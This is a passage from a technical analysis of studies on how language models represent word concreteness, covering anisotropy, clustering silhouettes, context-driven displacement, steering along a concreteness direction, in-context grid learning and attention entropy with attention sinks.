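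A general contraction explains these results better. If we reduce every distance in the text-only model by 15%, the predicted dispersions are 0.569, 0.579, 0.555, 0.545 and 0.484, all within 0.02 of the vision-language model's values. The silhouettes would not change, because $a(i)$ and $b(i)$ would shrink in the same proportion.

We can also estimate whether words in different bins moved closer together. The published table has another column, headed "Near. Cent.", which Roy and colleagues do not define. It is probably the cosine distance from the centre of each bin to the nearest other centre. Bins 2 and 3 have the same value in each model, 0.0146 for text and 0.0099 for vision, as they would if each was nearest to the other. If $D_b$ and $D_c$ are the dispersions of two bins and $\delta$ is the distance between their centres, the average cosine similarity between a word in one and a word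 in the other is approximately

$$\sqrt{(1 - D_b)(1 - D_c)}\;(1 - \delta)$$

This assumes that each centre is an average of vectors scaled to the same length.

The estimated similarity between bins 2 and 3 rises by about 0.11, from 0.328 in the text-only model to 0.434 in the vision-language model. Similarity within the two bins rises by 0.11 and 0.10, so words of different concreteness became more similar by about as much as words of the same concreteness did. The same calculation for bins 4 and 5 gives silhouettes of 0.077 and 0.063 for the most concrete words, close to the published 0.078 and 0.065, which suggests that we have interpreted the undefined column correctly.

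The distance from each bin's centre to its nearest neighbour fell by 32% to 40%, while the spread of words within the bins fell by 13% to 18%. The bins therefore moved closer together relative to their spread, whereas a sharper concreteness axis would have moved them apart.

These results don't explain why dispersion on the map fell from 0.76 to 0.66. The algorithm adjusts each $\sigma_i$ to the scale of the distances, so a uniform contraction would leave the map unchanged. The fall could come from a real change in which words are neighbours or just from a different random start.

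### Why all the vectors can move together

Cosine similarity is sensitive to any component that all the vectors share. The vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are at right angles, so their cosine distance is 1. If we add $(2, 2)$ to both, they become $(3, 2)$ and $(2, 3)$, and their cosine distance falls to 0.08. The difference between the vectors is the same as before, but they now share a large component that dominates the comparison.

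Vectors are anisotropic when they are spread unevenly over the possible directions. In 2019, Kawin Ethayarajh found strong anisotropy in three early language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. In the last layer of GPT-2, even words picked at random had an average cosine similarity close to 1. A similarity as high as 0.9 between "banana" and "lemon" in that layer would therefore be lower than the similarity of two unrelated words.

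William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel showed in 2021 that much of this similarity can come from a few dominant dimensions, often only one to three of the hundreds of numbers in a vector. If one number were near 50 for every word and the rest were near 1 or −1, cosine similarity would depend mostly on the 50s, even if the differences in meaning were in the other numbers. Timkey and van Schijndel also found that the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that mattered most to the models' behaviour.

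Later researchers disagreed about whether anisotropy is unavoidable. In 2024, Nathan Godey and colleagues argued that it is inherent to self-attention, while Anemily Machina and Robert Mercer found that the larger models in the Pythia family largely avoid it. Machina and Mercer traced this to the final normalisation step, which rescales the hidden states before the model predicts the next word. Normalisation can change cosine distances considerably, and Roy and colleagues do not say whether they took the last-layer vectors before or after it.

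The Llama results are consistent with this. In the text-only model, words in bins 2 and 3 have an average similarity of about 0.33 whether or not they come from the same bin, so nearly all of that similarity is common to words in general. The vision-language model has a larger common component. In principle, a change in a single dominant dimension could produce this difference without affecting how the model distinguishes concrete words from abstract ones.

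A different model version or a different prompt could shift all the vectors, and either might also explain the accuracy gap.

### What a sound test needs

To compare the models properly, researchers should use the original vectors and give both models the same words in the same sentences. Before measuring distances, they should centre the vectors by subtracting each model's average vector, which removes the common component. They should also repeat the test after dividing each dimension by its standard deviation, so that a few dominant dimensions do not determine the result.

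Shuffling the concreteness labels among the words and recalculating the silhouettes many times shows what scores to expect by chance. Random labels will usually give silhouettes slightly below zero, because $b(i)$ uses whichever other group happens to be nearest. A score of −0.03 may therefore be typical of chance, and 0.078 may be well above chance even though it is small. Repeatedly drawing random samples of the words and checking how often the same model scores higher helps judge a difference such as 0.078 against 0.065.

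The words in different bins should also be matched for frequency, since averaging affects rare and common words differently. If a word occurs $n$ times, its average vector is roughly

$$\bar h(w) = m(w) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $m(w)$ is the average the word would have over unlimited text, and $\varepsilon$ is variation due to the particular sentences. A word that occurs four times retains half of that variation, while one that occurs 400 times retains a twentieth. A bin with many rare words would therefore look more dispersed even if its words were just as similar in meaning.

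Words should also be matched by part of speech. The most concrete words are probably mostly nouns, and the model uses a token's last-layer state to predict the next token. "Banana" and "hammer" may therefore have similar vectors because similar words tend to follow nouns. The tight cluster of concrete words would then reflect grammar. Testing only nouns and repeating the analysis at earlier layers would help separate grammar from concreteness.

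If the researchers also draw t-SNE maps, they should use several random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting positions, and report how much the dispersion varies. This would show whether the two models differ more than two maps of the same model do, though it would not correct the maps' distortions. Ideally, they would also train each kind of model several times, as Mickus and colleagues did with small models, but that would be very expensive for models the size of Llama.

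Even a well-designed clustering test could miss a concreteness axis, a direction along which vectors change steadily from abstract to concrete. Suppose vectors have 100 independent dimensions with the same spread, and the averages for concrete and abstract words differ on only one of them, by four standard deviations. A cutoff halfway between those two averages would classify about 98% of words correctly. But the silhouette would be only about 0.04, because the other 99 dimensions would add so much distance between words in the same group. So the near-zero silhouettes in the Llama models show that concreteness does not organise the space as a whole, but they do not rule out a concreteness axis.

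A better test for an axis is to fit a linear regression that predicts human ratings from some of the words' vectors, then check its predictions on other words. More accurate predictions for the vision-language model, after the same matching and shuffling, would support the claim that its axis is clearer. Roy and colleagues do not report such a test.

### What a concreteness axis would show about grounding

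Results from Köper and Schulte im Walde, and from Iaia and colleagues, already show that models can distinguish concrete from abstract words without images. Roy and colleagues cite work on estimating concreteness from text-based vectors by Charbonnier and Wartena (2019) and Wartena (2024).

A model could learn a concreteness axis from text alone. People write about eating, carrying, dropping and buying bananas, but they rarely use these verbs with "justice". A model that learns which words occur in similar sentences will separate the two words whether or not it connects "banana" with a shape or colour. So an axis alone, like agreement with human ratings, does not show where the information came from.

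An axis from abstract to concrete would be better evidence of grounding if it became clearer after training on images but not after training on the captions alone. This evidence would still be limited, because the axis only shows how concrete a word like "banana" is and leaves out what we can perceive about a banana.

Differences between the senses would be more informative. If images add visual knowledge, training on them should mainly affect words that people associate strongly with sight, rather than equally concrete words that they associate with hearing. A general contraction would affect both groups alike.

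Researchers could also test particular visual details. A coin and a manhole cover are both flat, round and often metal, but people seldom write about them together. If a model learns from images what these objects look like, its vectors for "coin" and "manhole cover" should move closer together relative to those for "coin" and "ladder." Researchers would need many such pairs, matched for concreteness and frequency, and would have to check that the captions don't already describe the similarity.

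## Geometry: how context moves a word's representation

Roy and colleagues averaged each word's hidden states across all its occurrences, so their clustering results can't show how much context changes a word's representation. Researchers can measure this by comparing the same word's hidden states in different contexts.

Let $r(w,c)$ be the hidden state of word $w$ in context $c$ at a given layer, and let $c_0$ be a neutral context. The displacement of the word is

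$$\phi(w,c) = r(w,c) - r(w,c_0)$$

Suppose the state of "banana" is $(3,4)$ in the neutral context, $(3,5)$ after a sentence about painting and $(4,4)$ after a sentence about cooking. Both displacements from the neutral state have length 1, a fifth of the neutral vector's length, but they are at right angles. If a study reported only distances, the two contexts would appear to have the same effect.

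The causal mask limits what this measure can detect, because a word's hidden state can reflect only the words before it. The state at "window" is the same in "a window of opportunity" as in "a window of coloured glass". The effect of any context after the word has to be measured elsewhere.

### Clouds of points and fields of arrows

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied 23 base models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They describe a concept as a cloud of points, $\{r(w,c_1), \dots, r(w,c_N)\}$, one for each context the word appears in. They describe a change of context as a vector field, where each word has an arrow showing how its representation moves when the same change is applied to every word.

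They obtained the fields by putting about 1,000 words into six short prompts. The neutral prompt was "Thinking of the following concept:" followed by the word. The other five directed the model to the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes or general knowledge about it, giving five fields per layer in each model.

Hu and colleagues stress that no single direction dominates these fields. In the four models they analysed most closely, the first principal component (the direction of greatest variation) explained only 7% to 15% of the variance. But this type of analysis normally subtracts the average arrow first, so it describes only how the arrows differ from each other. The arrows were typically about 38° to 50° from the average direction, whereas unrelated directions in so many dimensions would be close to 90° apart. At those angles, the average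 direction accounts for roughly 40% to 60% of an arrow's squared length. Much of the movement is therefore common to all the words, and some of it may come simply from differences in the prompts' wording and length.

For each word, they then calculated the length of its arrow divided by the length of its neutral vector. They also calculated its directional deviation, the angle between its arrow and the field's average direction. They correlated both measures with human concreteness ratings and with lexical density, the word's average similarity to other words in word2vec. They chose the words so that concreteness and density were almost uncorrelated (−0.02). The table gives the range of rank correlations across the four models at three network depths.

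| Word property | Measure | 25% depth | 50% depth | 75% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | Relative length | −0.13 to −0.07 | −0.07 to 0.13 | 0.07 to 0.22 |
| Concreteness | Directional deviation | −0.41 to −0.22 | −0.32 to −0.23 | −0.28 to −0.21 |
| Density | Relative length | −0.32 to −0.28 | −0.32 to −0.27 | −0.31 to −0.22 |
| Density | Directional deviation | −0.23 to −0.11 | −0.22 to −0.15 | −0.16 to −0.10 |

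Abstract words moved in less typical directions than concrete words in every model and at every depth. The relationship is modest, since a correlation of −0.3 accounts for about 9% of the variation in ranks. Concreteness correlated only weakly with how far words moved, and the sign of that correlation changed with depth. At 75% depth, concrete words moved slightly farther than abstract words in all four models.

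Hu and colleagues interpret the result for direction as evidence that abstract concepts, which lack strong links to perception, move in more variable directions from one context to another. Directional deviation doesn't measure this, because it compares a word with other words in the same context. Suppose the average direction is 0° in each of two contexts. If the arrow for "justice" points to 60° in both, its deviation is 60°. If the arrow for "banana" points to 30° in one and −30° in the other, its deviation is only 30°. "Justice" would count as the more variable word, even though its direction stays the same between contexts while that of "banana" changes by 60°.

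The average direction also depends on which words are in the set. If concrete words move in similar directions, the average will be closer to those directions, and abstract words will deviate from it more. The correlation could then mean that concrete words are a more uniform group, which is a different finding.

The clouds would provide a better test. Hu and colleagues built them for 40 words, from "belief" to "carpet", using 100 Wikipedia passages per word. However, they used them to compare models with each other and did not report whether the clouds for abstract words were larger. The size of a cloud is easy to calculate:

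$$V_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\| r(w,c_i) - \bar r(w) \right\|^2$$

where $\bar r(w)$ is the average of the word's hidden states. With more words, matched for frequency and number of senses, a negative correlation between $V_w$ and concreteness would be direct evidence that context moves abstract words more.

The fields seem to share a structure across models. For each held-out word, Hu and colleagues found which other words moved in similar directions in Qwen2.5 7B. They then predicted how the held-out word would move in a second model by averaging the other words' arrows in that model, giving more weight to the more similar words. For Llama 3.1 8B and two other models, these predictions were clearly better than predictions with the weights shuffled. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one model, though models trained on similar text might be expected to develop similar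 patterns.

### Literal and figurative uses of the same noun

Ghosh and Jiang examined a change of meaning that people easily recognise, between literal and figurative uses of a noun. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-OSS 20B. They gave the model a whole sentence and then asked how concrete the noun was in that sentence, on a scale of 1 to 5. They used the hidden state of the question's last token instead of the noun's own, because the last token can draw on the entire sentence, including the words after the noun.

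They trained a small neural network to predict the noun's human rating from this state, using 25,000 sentences from Wikipedia, and repeated the test with the sentence removed. They also recorded the model's own rating. The table shows the correlations with the human ratings.

| Model | Predicted from hidden state, with sentence | Predicted from hidden state, noun alone | Model's own rating, with sentence | Model's own rating, noun alone |
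|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

People rated the nouns without seeing them in sentences, so the correlation should fall if the sentence changed how the model represented the noun. But the layout of the prompt could also lower the correlation. In a separate check, it was about 0.98 when the noun was the last word in the prompt and about 0.80 when other words followed it.

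The figure of 0.98 may also be too high, since it exceeds even the correlation of 0.92 between the two collections of human ratings. The 25,000 sentences contained 15,853 different nouns, so some nouns occurred more than once, and Ghosh and Jiang do not say whether any noun appeared in both the training set and the test set. With the sentence removed, two prompts about the same noun are identical. If one was used for training and the other for testing, the network could have memorised the rating. This would inflate the score for nouns alone more than the score with sentences, and exaggerate the effect of context.

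For nouns alone, the correlation stayed high throughout the network, but with the sentence it peaked in the early layers, declined, and then recovered somewhat near the end, most noticeably in Gemma. Ghosh and Jiang infer that early layers represent a word's usual concreteness and later layers increasingly adjust it to the sentence.

A second experiment suggests that context has an effect much earlier. Ghosh and Jiang had GPT-5.1 write a literal and a figurative sentence for each of 600 very concrete nouns, such as "The rusty chain bound the old gate shut" and "The chain of events led to the company's downfall". Two people checked the sentences, and the test used 500 pairs. The network trained on Wikipedia then predicted the concreteness of each noun in its sentence. In Llama, from about layer 2 of 32, the predictions were above the human ratings for literal uses and below them for figurative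 uses. The predictions for the two uses stayed apart through the final layer. The other models showed a similar pattern. The difference was smaller for verbs, such as "grasped" in "grasped the ball" and "grasped the opportunity".

Layer 2 is surprisingly early for a model to distinguish a figurative chain from a real one. A simpler explanation is that the last token's representation reflected the concreteness of the surrounding words. The literal sentence contains "rusty" and "gate", and the figurative one contains "events" and "downfall". Sentences that place a real chain among abstract words, such as "The theft of the chain caused moral outrage", would separate the two explanations. If the predicted concreteness of "chain" was low there too, the early layers would be representing the topic of the sentence rather than the meaning of the noun.

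### A concreteness direction

The near-zero silhouette scores in the Llama models left open whether a single direction runs from abstract to concrete. Ghosh and Jiang looked for one by subtracting, at every layer, the average state for nouns rated 2 or lower from the average for nouns rated 4 or higher. They then extracted the main direction the resulting vectors shared and scored each literal and figurative sentence by how far its state lay along that direction.

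All four models have a concreteness direction. From the middle layers onwards, it separated literal from figurative sentences with an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of about 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen literal sentence would score higher than a randomly chosen figurative one about 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Ghosh and Jiang go further and claim that the models compress concreteness into one dimension, because adding a second, third or fourth direction lowered the AUROC. But they combined the directions by averaging their scores, and the method that produces the directions leaves their signs arbitrary. Adding an informative direction with the wrong sign could therefore lower the AUROC. Fitting a weight for each direction would be a fairer test.

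The direction also worked on two existing collections of idioms and two of metaphors, now using the noun's own hidden state. Llama's AUROC on these was between 0.93 and 0.96. On ConMeC, a collection of metonymy, it was only 0.60. Metonymy uses one thing to stand for another, as in "The city attacked the new policy", where "city" means its people. Ghosh and Jiang suggest that metonymy changes a noun's concreteness less than metaphor does. The causal mask could be another reason, because it keeps the noun's hidden state from using later words, such as the verb that reveals the metonymy in this example. A classifier trained on the full vectors reached only 0.63, which fits either explanation.

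To test whether the direction affects what a model writes, Ghosh and Jiang asked each model to rewrite sentences "clearly and naturally" while changing its hidden states at one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha u$$

Here $u$ is the concreteness direction, scaled to a length of 1, and $\alpha$ was 40 for a more literal rewrite and −40 for a more figurative one. Human judges assessed 100 rewrites of each kind.

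| Model | Literal to figurative, steered | Unsteered | Figurative to literal, steered | Unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 0 | 71 | 42 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10 | 0 | 68 | 45 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 | 0 | 67 | 52 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 15 | 0 | 75 | 39 |

For instance, Llama kept the metaphor of a woman as "the gatekeeper of her family's secrets" when unsteered, but when steered it wrote that the secrets were "her responsibility to keep". Steering added between 15 and 36 literal rewrites out of 100, so changing the states clearly affected the output. But Ghosh and Jiang do not report steering with a random direction of the same length, which would show how much of the effect was specific to this direction. They also acknowledge that the direction may include other properties that vary with concreteness. A direction for plain style might have a similar effect on rewrites.

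### Do abstract words depend more on context?

Context availability theory predicts that they do. Hu and colleagues' results for direction are loosely consistent with this, but their results for distance are not. Their distance measure also has a weakness. It divides by the length of the neutral vector, which makes every movement look small if all the vectors share a large component, as in an anisotropic model.

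Ghosh and Jiang's figurative experiment can't test the prediction, because all of its nouns were very concrete. Their Wikipedia sentences included abstract nouns, so they could have checked whether adding the sentence changed the predictions more for those nouns. They report only the overall correlations.

A larger displacement may not be the right thing to look for, because the theory is about how much context helps someone understand a word, and a vector can move a long way without the word becoming any easier to understand. A figurative sentence can move a concrete noun such as "chain" far from its clear usual meaning. An abstract word such as "justice" may need a sentence to make it specific, but move only slightly in that sentence.

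### Encoding context and using it

A displacement shows that the model has encoded something about the context, meaning that its hidden states vary with the context. The model uses the context only if this difference also affects its answer. Ghosh and Jiang's results suggest that a model can encode much more than it uses. A network could predict human ratings from Llama's hidden states with a correlation of 0.88, but Llama's own ratings had a correlation of only 0.66 with the human ones. Part of this gap is expected, since the researchers trained the network on human ratings and did not train Llama on them.

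The distinction is easier to study when the context gives familiar words a new role. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "bird" at random on a grid. They took a random walk on the grid, moving from each word to one of its neighbours, and gave Llama 3.1 8B the resulting list of words but not the grid. To predict a valid next word, the model had to infer from the list which words were neighbours.

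They tracked the arrangement of the hidden states with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{i,j}\,\|h_i - h_j\|^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average recent hidden state of word $i$, and $A_{i,j}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. As the list got longer, the energy fell, and a plot of the vectors along their two main directions of variation came to look like the grid. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganised its representations to fit the new structure, and that this allowed it to perform the task.

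Another of their experiments shows why the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. They arranged the days of the week in a ring in a scrambled order. The two largest directions of variation in the representation still followed the normal week, and the new order appeared only in the third and fourth. But with enough context, the model's predictions followed the new order.

A model's hidden states can also reflect a structure from the context that the model fails to use. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation "deployable" in a context if it plays a causal role in the response, and "inert" if it does not. They repeated the grid task with three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B. The next word was usually valid when the walk was part of the model's own unfinished reply, so that it only had to continue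 the list. The models often failed when the walk was in the user's message and they had to answer after a few formatting tokens, even though their hidden states reflected the grid about equally well in both cases.

In a harder task, Lepori and colleagues followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two steps below it, and then gave the model a new word. On a grid of 16 words, the models got about 40% right at best. When the prompt gave each word's coordinates, some exceeded 75%, so difficulty with the rule can't fully explain the low scores. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning before answering, did better when the words were arranged in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

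Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert. They infer this from the models' failures and did not test whether changing the hidden states changed the answers. The hidden states also reflected the grid less clearly in the examples of the rule than in the walk. The models may therefore have partly lost the structure by the time the task required it, rather than retaining it without using it.

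A simpler mechanism might explain both the successes and the failures. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) argues that the model can do the original task by copying. An induction circuit is a set of attention heads that implement the rule "if B followed A earlier, predict B the next time A appears". In a random walk, the next word is always a neighbour, so this rule produces valid answers without any representation of the whole grid. Disabling these heads made the model substantially worse at the task. Copying would also work better when the current word is the last token in the input, as when the model continues a list, than when formatting tokens follow it.

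The arrangement of the vectors could be a by-product of the same circuit, which includes heads that pass information from each token to the next. Suppose the words' vectors start out at right angles with a length of 1, and such a head adds the previous word's vector to the current one. In a random walk around a ring of ten words, each word follows each of its two neighbours half the time, so its average state becomes

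$$h_i = e_i + \tfrac{1}{2}e_{i-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}e_{i+1}$$

where $e_i$ is the starting vector of word $i$. The cosine similarity is then 0.67 between neighbours, 0.17 between words two steps apart and 0 between words farther apart. This is enough for the vectors to form a ring, even though the head only ever looked one word back.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief or Circuitry?* that copying and a representation of the overall structure both contribute. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring. When both used the same 16 words in equal proportions, plots of Llama's hidden states showed the two structures in separate directions. They think copying alone would blend them. But although the ring was visible in the plots, normalised Dirichlet energy in their test of the ring rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the context grew, and a higher value means a poorer match.

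They also copied the last token's hidden state from a run on the grid into a run on the ring. In late layers, this transferred almost all of the preference for grid neighbours, which is unsurprising because the model predicts the next word from that token's final state. It also raised the probability of grid neighbours that had never been adjacent in the ring walk. The model could not have copied those pairs from the ring walk, but an induction circuit could have found them during the grid run that produced the copied state.

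Kowalyshyn and colleagues' steering test is more informative. They took the average difference between hidden states in grid and ring contexts and added five times that difference to the last token's hidden state in new ring contexts. This shifted predictions about 45% of the way towards those in a grid context, while a random vector of the same length and a vector calculated from shuffled labels had almost no effect. So the hidden states contain information about which structure the context came from, and that information can change the predicted next word. But this information may only distinguish grid contexts from ring contexts, so the result does not show that the model uses the map-like arrangement of the words.

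## Attention entropy: the formula and the concreteness result

Roy and colleagues also used the models' attention weights to test their prediction that abstract words spread their attention more widely than concrete ones. They expected this difference to be larger in the models trained with images.

### What the formula measures

For token $i$ in one attention head, attention entropy is

$$H(i) = -\sum_{j \le i} A_{i,j}\,\log A_{i,j}$$

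where $A_{i,j}$ is the token's attention weight on token $j$, and a weight of 0 adds nothing to the sum. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when all the attention is on one token. It reaches its maximum, $\log i$, when the token attends equally to all $i$ tokens it can see.

If a token attends equally to four tokens, each weight is 0.25 and the entropy is $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats. If it attends to three tokens with weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is $-0.90\ln 0.90 - 2 \times 0.05\ln 0.05 = 0.39$ nats.

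Suppose a model has read "Ripe bananas are blue" and is about to answer a question about their colour. The head's 0.90 weight could be on "blue", which answers the question, or on a marker at the start of the input, which contains no information about bananas. The entropy is 0.39 in both cases, because the formula depends only on the sizes of the weights and not on which tokens receive them. Entropy therefore measures how widely a head spreads its attention, not how much the model uses the passage.

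High entropy is just as ambiguous. A token that attends equally to ten others might be combining useful information from all of them, or the model might have failed to identify the one that matters.

### The correlations in the Llama models

For each token, Roy and colleagues averaged the entropy over all the heads in a layer. They then correlated these averages with the words' concreteness scores, layer by layer. They predicted a negative correlation, which would mean that more concrete words have more focused attention.

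| Model | Mean correlation over layers | Square of the mean | Mean of the squares | Most negative layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B text | −0.12 | 1.4% | 2.4% | −0.32 |
| 11B vision | −0.16 | 2.6% | 3.2% | −0.31 |
| 70B text | −0.02 | 0.04% | 1.6% | −0.27 |
| 90B vision | −0.10 | 1.0% | 2.0% | −0.34 |

A squared correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other explains. The fourth column averages the squared correlations across layers, so that positive and negative correlations do not cancel out. On average, concreteness explains only 2% to 3% of the variation in entropy within a layer, and about 12% in the layer with the strongest correlation.

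In the small pair, the correlations are strongest in the first half of the network. They average −0.20 for the text model and −0.23 for the vision model over the first 16 layers, compared with −0.04 and −0.08 over the last 16. Roy and colleagues suggest that the models respond to concreteness early and that later layers relate more to the task. They think image training stabilises the representations of concrete words, so that the model can process them with more focused attention.

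The large pair fits this account less well. In the 70B text model, the correlation weakens to around zero after the first ten layers, returns to about −0.25 a third of the way through the network, and then becomes mostly positive. It is significantly positive in 31 of the last 48 layers, compared with 14 in the 90B vision model. In those layers, more concrete words have more diffuse attention, the opposite of the prediction.

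About three quarters of the difference between the two large models comes from these last 48 layers, where the correlation averages about +0.05 in the text model and −0.05 in the vision model. The squared correlations there average about 1.0% and 0.8%, so concreteness is no more closely related to attention in the vision model than in the text model. The models differ mainly in the direction of the relationship, which is not what Roy and colleagues mean by "a sharper abstract–concrete separation".

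It is also unclear what each data point represents. The published p-values for the large pair imply roughly 7,000 to 9,000 data points per layer, but the benchmark questions contain more than 700,000 words. Roy and colleagues may have averaged over all occurrences of each word, as they did for the 8,000 words in their clustering analysis, or they may have used a sample of tokens. The choice affects how much a word's position or frequency could influence the results.

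### A test that treats layers as independent samples

Roy and colleagues compared the models in each pair using paired t-tests across layers. They describe the mean differences, 0.038 for the small pair ($t = 6.63$) and 0.075 for the large pair ($t = 13.44$), as differences in attention entropy. But both figures match the gaps between the models' correlations, so the tests must have compared correlations. The study does not report the entropies themselves, so we can't tell whether image training made attention more or less diffuse overall.

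A t-test assumes that its observations are independent. Layers are not, because each one revises the hidden states it receives from the layer below, and all of them process the same words. In the small pair, the gap in one layer has a correlation of about 0.47 with the gap in the next. If this dependence fades steadily with distance, the number of independent layers is roughly

$$32 \times \frac{1 - 0.47}{1 + 0.47} \approx 12$$

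which would reduce $t$ from 6.6 to about 4. A difference that large would still be unlikely to arise by chance.

However, the test can only show that the gap is consistent across the layers of one pair of models. Showing that image training generally produces such a gap would require several separately trained pairs, and the study has only one pair of each size. The doubts about whether the two models in a pair were properly matched also apply here.

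### The Qwen2 check

Roy and colleagues repeated the attention analysis on Alibaba's text model Qwen2 7B and its vision-language version, but their two descriptions of the result contradict each other. In an appendix, they write that the pair shows no significant gap and call this "a negative result". In the limitations section, they write that the pair "successfully replicated" the stronger separation in the vision model.

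The appendix describes the data more accurately. The plotted correlations for both models lie between about 0.04 and 0.08, so concreteness explains less than 1% of the variation in entropy. Because the correlations are positive, concrete words in Qwen2 have slightly more diffuse attention than abstract words, with or without image training.

Roy and colleagues suggest that Qwen2 represents concreteness less well because its training data mixed Chinese with English. That might explain correlations near zero, but not positive ones. Ghosh and Jiang's results also count against this explanation. They predicted concreteness ratings from the hidden states of Qwen3 8B, a later model in the same family, almost as accurately as from those of Llama 3.1 8B. A model can evidently represent concreteness well even if the spread of its attention doesn't reflect it.

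### Position in the text

Several properties of the measurement, including token position, could produce correlations of this size even if concreteness had no effect on attention. The causal mask lets later tokens attend to more of the text, so their maximum entropy is higher: 1.61 nats for the fifth token and 3.91 for the fiftieth. If "banana" was the fifth token, "justice" was the fiftieth, and both spread their attention evenly over all the tokens available to them, "justice" would appear far more dependent on context only because it came later.

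Concrete and abstract words probably differ in their typical positions. In a multiple-choice prompt, for example, the answer options come after the question and are often short noun phrases. Prompt length also varies between benchmarks, so a benchmark with long prompts and many abstract words would produce a negative correlation, while one with long prompts and many concrete words would produce a positive one. Roy and colleagues do not describe any adjustment for position.

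Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times*, did adjust for it. They left out each token's weight on itself, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, and divided the entropy by its maximum:

$$\text{normalised entropy}(i) = -\frac{1}{\log(i-1)}\sum_{j<i}\tilde{A}_{i,j}\,\log\tilde{A}_{i,j}$$

where $\tilde{A}_{i,j}$ is the rescaled weight. The result runs from 0 to 1 at every position. When Oh and Schuler tried entropy without these adjustments, their statistical models failed to converge properly.

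Dividing by the maximum does not remove every effect of position. If a head always attends equally to the four tokens before the current one, its entropy is 1.39 everywhere, but its normalised entropy falls from 1 at the fifth token to 0.30 at the 101st. A safer control is to compare words at the same position, or to include position in the statistical model as well.

### Attention sinks

A larger problem is that language models give much of their attention to the first token of the input, whatever it is. Xiao and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" for a token that attracts attention in this way in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while looking for an efficient way to process very long texts. One way to save memory is to keep only the most recent tokens. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*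 (2026), the model's predictions became drastically worse as soon as the first few tokens were dropped, and keeping just four of them solved the problem.

Llama models have strong attention sinks. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counted the heads that gave the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average. In Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads did so on ordinary text and 91% on random token sequences, so the sink hardly depends on what the text means. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt goes to the marker that begins the sequence. Sinks also appear outside the Llama family. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) gives a figure of 52% for the first token in GPT2-Medium.

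The causal mask helps explain why the sink is usually the first token. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later token can attend to the first one, but the first one never receives information from any other. A head's weights must also sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to add must still attend to something. In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vector has a much smaller norm than those of other tokens, so attending to it changes the hidden state very little. When they trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with a form of attention whose weights need not sum to 1, no sinks appeared.

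Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they prevent tokens from mixing too much information across many layers. In Gemma 7B, they changed a single word in the input, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the effect spread to other tokens' hidden states. Removing the starting token made the effect spread much further and made attention much smoother in the heads they plotted. So if the text and vision models in the Llama comparison received different starting tokens, their entropies could differ for that reason alone.

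One head in Gemma 7B shows why low entropy is hard to interpret. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise, it attends to the starting marker. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker has the shortest, so the head changes the hidden state a lot in the first case and hardly at all in the second. Its attention is highly concentrated in both cases, so its entropy would be low whether the head is active or idle.

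We can calculate how much a sink affects entropy. Let $s$ be the weight on the sink and $H'$ the entropy of the remaining weights after rescaling them to sum to 1. Then

$$H = -s\ln s - (1-s)\ln(1-s) + (1-s)H'$$

Suppose a token gives 0.8 of its attention to the sink and spreads the rest equally over 20 other tokens. Its entropy is 1.10. If it spreads the rest over only 10 tokens, the entropy falls slightly, to 0.96. But if it gives the sink 0.6 and spreads the rest over the same 20 tokens, the entropy rises to 1.87. With a strong sink, a modest change in the weight on the first token can therefore change the entropy more than halving the number of other tokens the head attends to.

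The negative correlations in the Llama models might mean only that concrete words give more attention to the first token. That would suggest that concrete words take in less from the surrounding text, not that they focus on a few relevant words. Reporting $s$ and $H'$ separately would distinguish the two explanations.

Researchers disagree about whether sinks are idle. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* contrasts two views. In one, a sink is a null position for heads with nothing to attend to. In the other, the model stores information there to use later. *BOS Summary* (2026) also cites work arguing that a sink contains structured, global information that affects the output. In a text-only prompt, the causal mask prevents the first token from storing information about a later passage, but a sink after the passage could store it.

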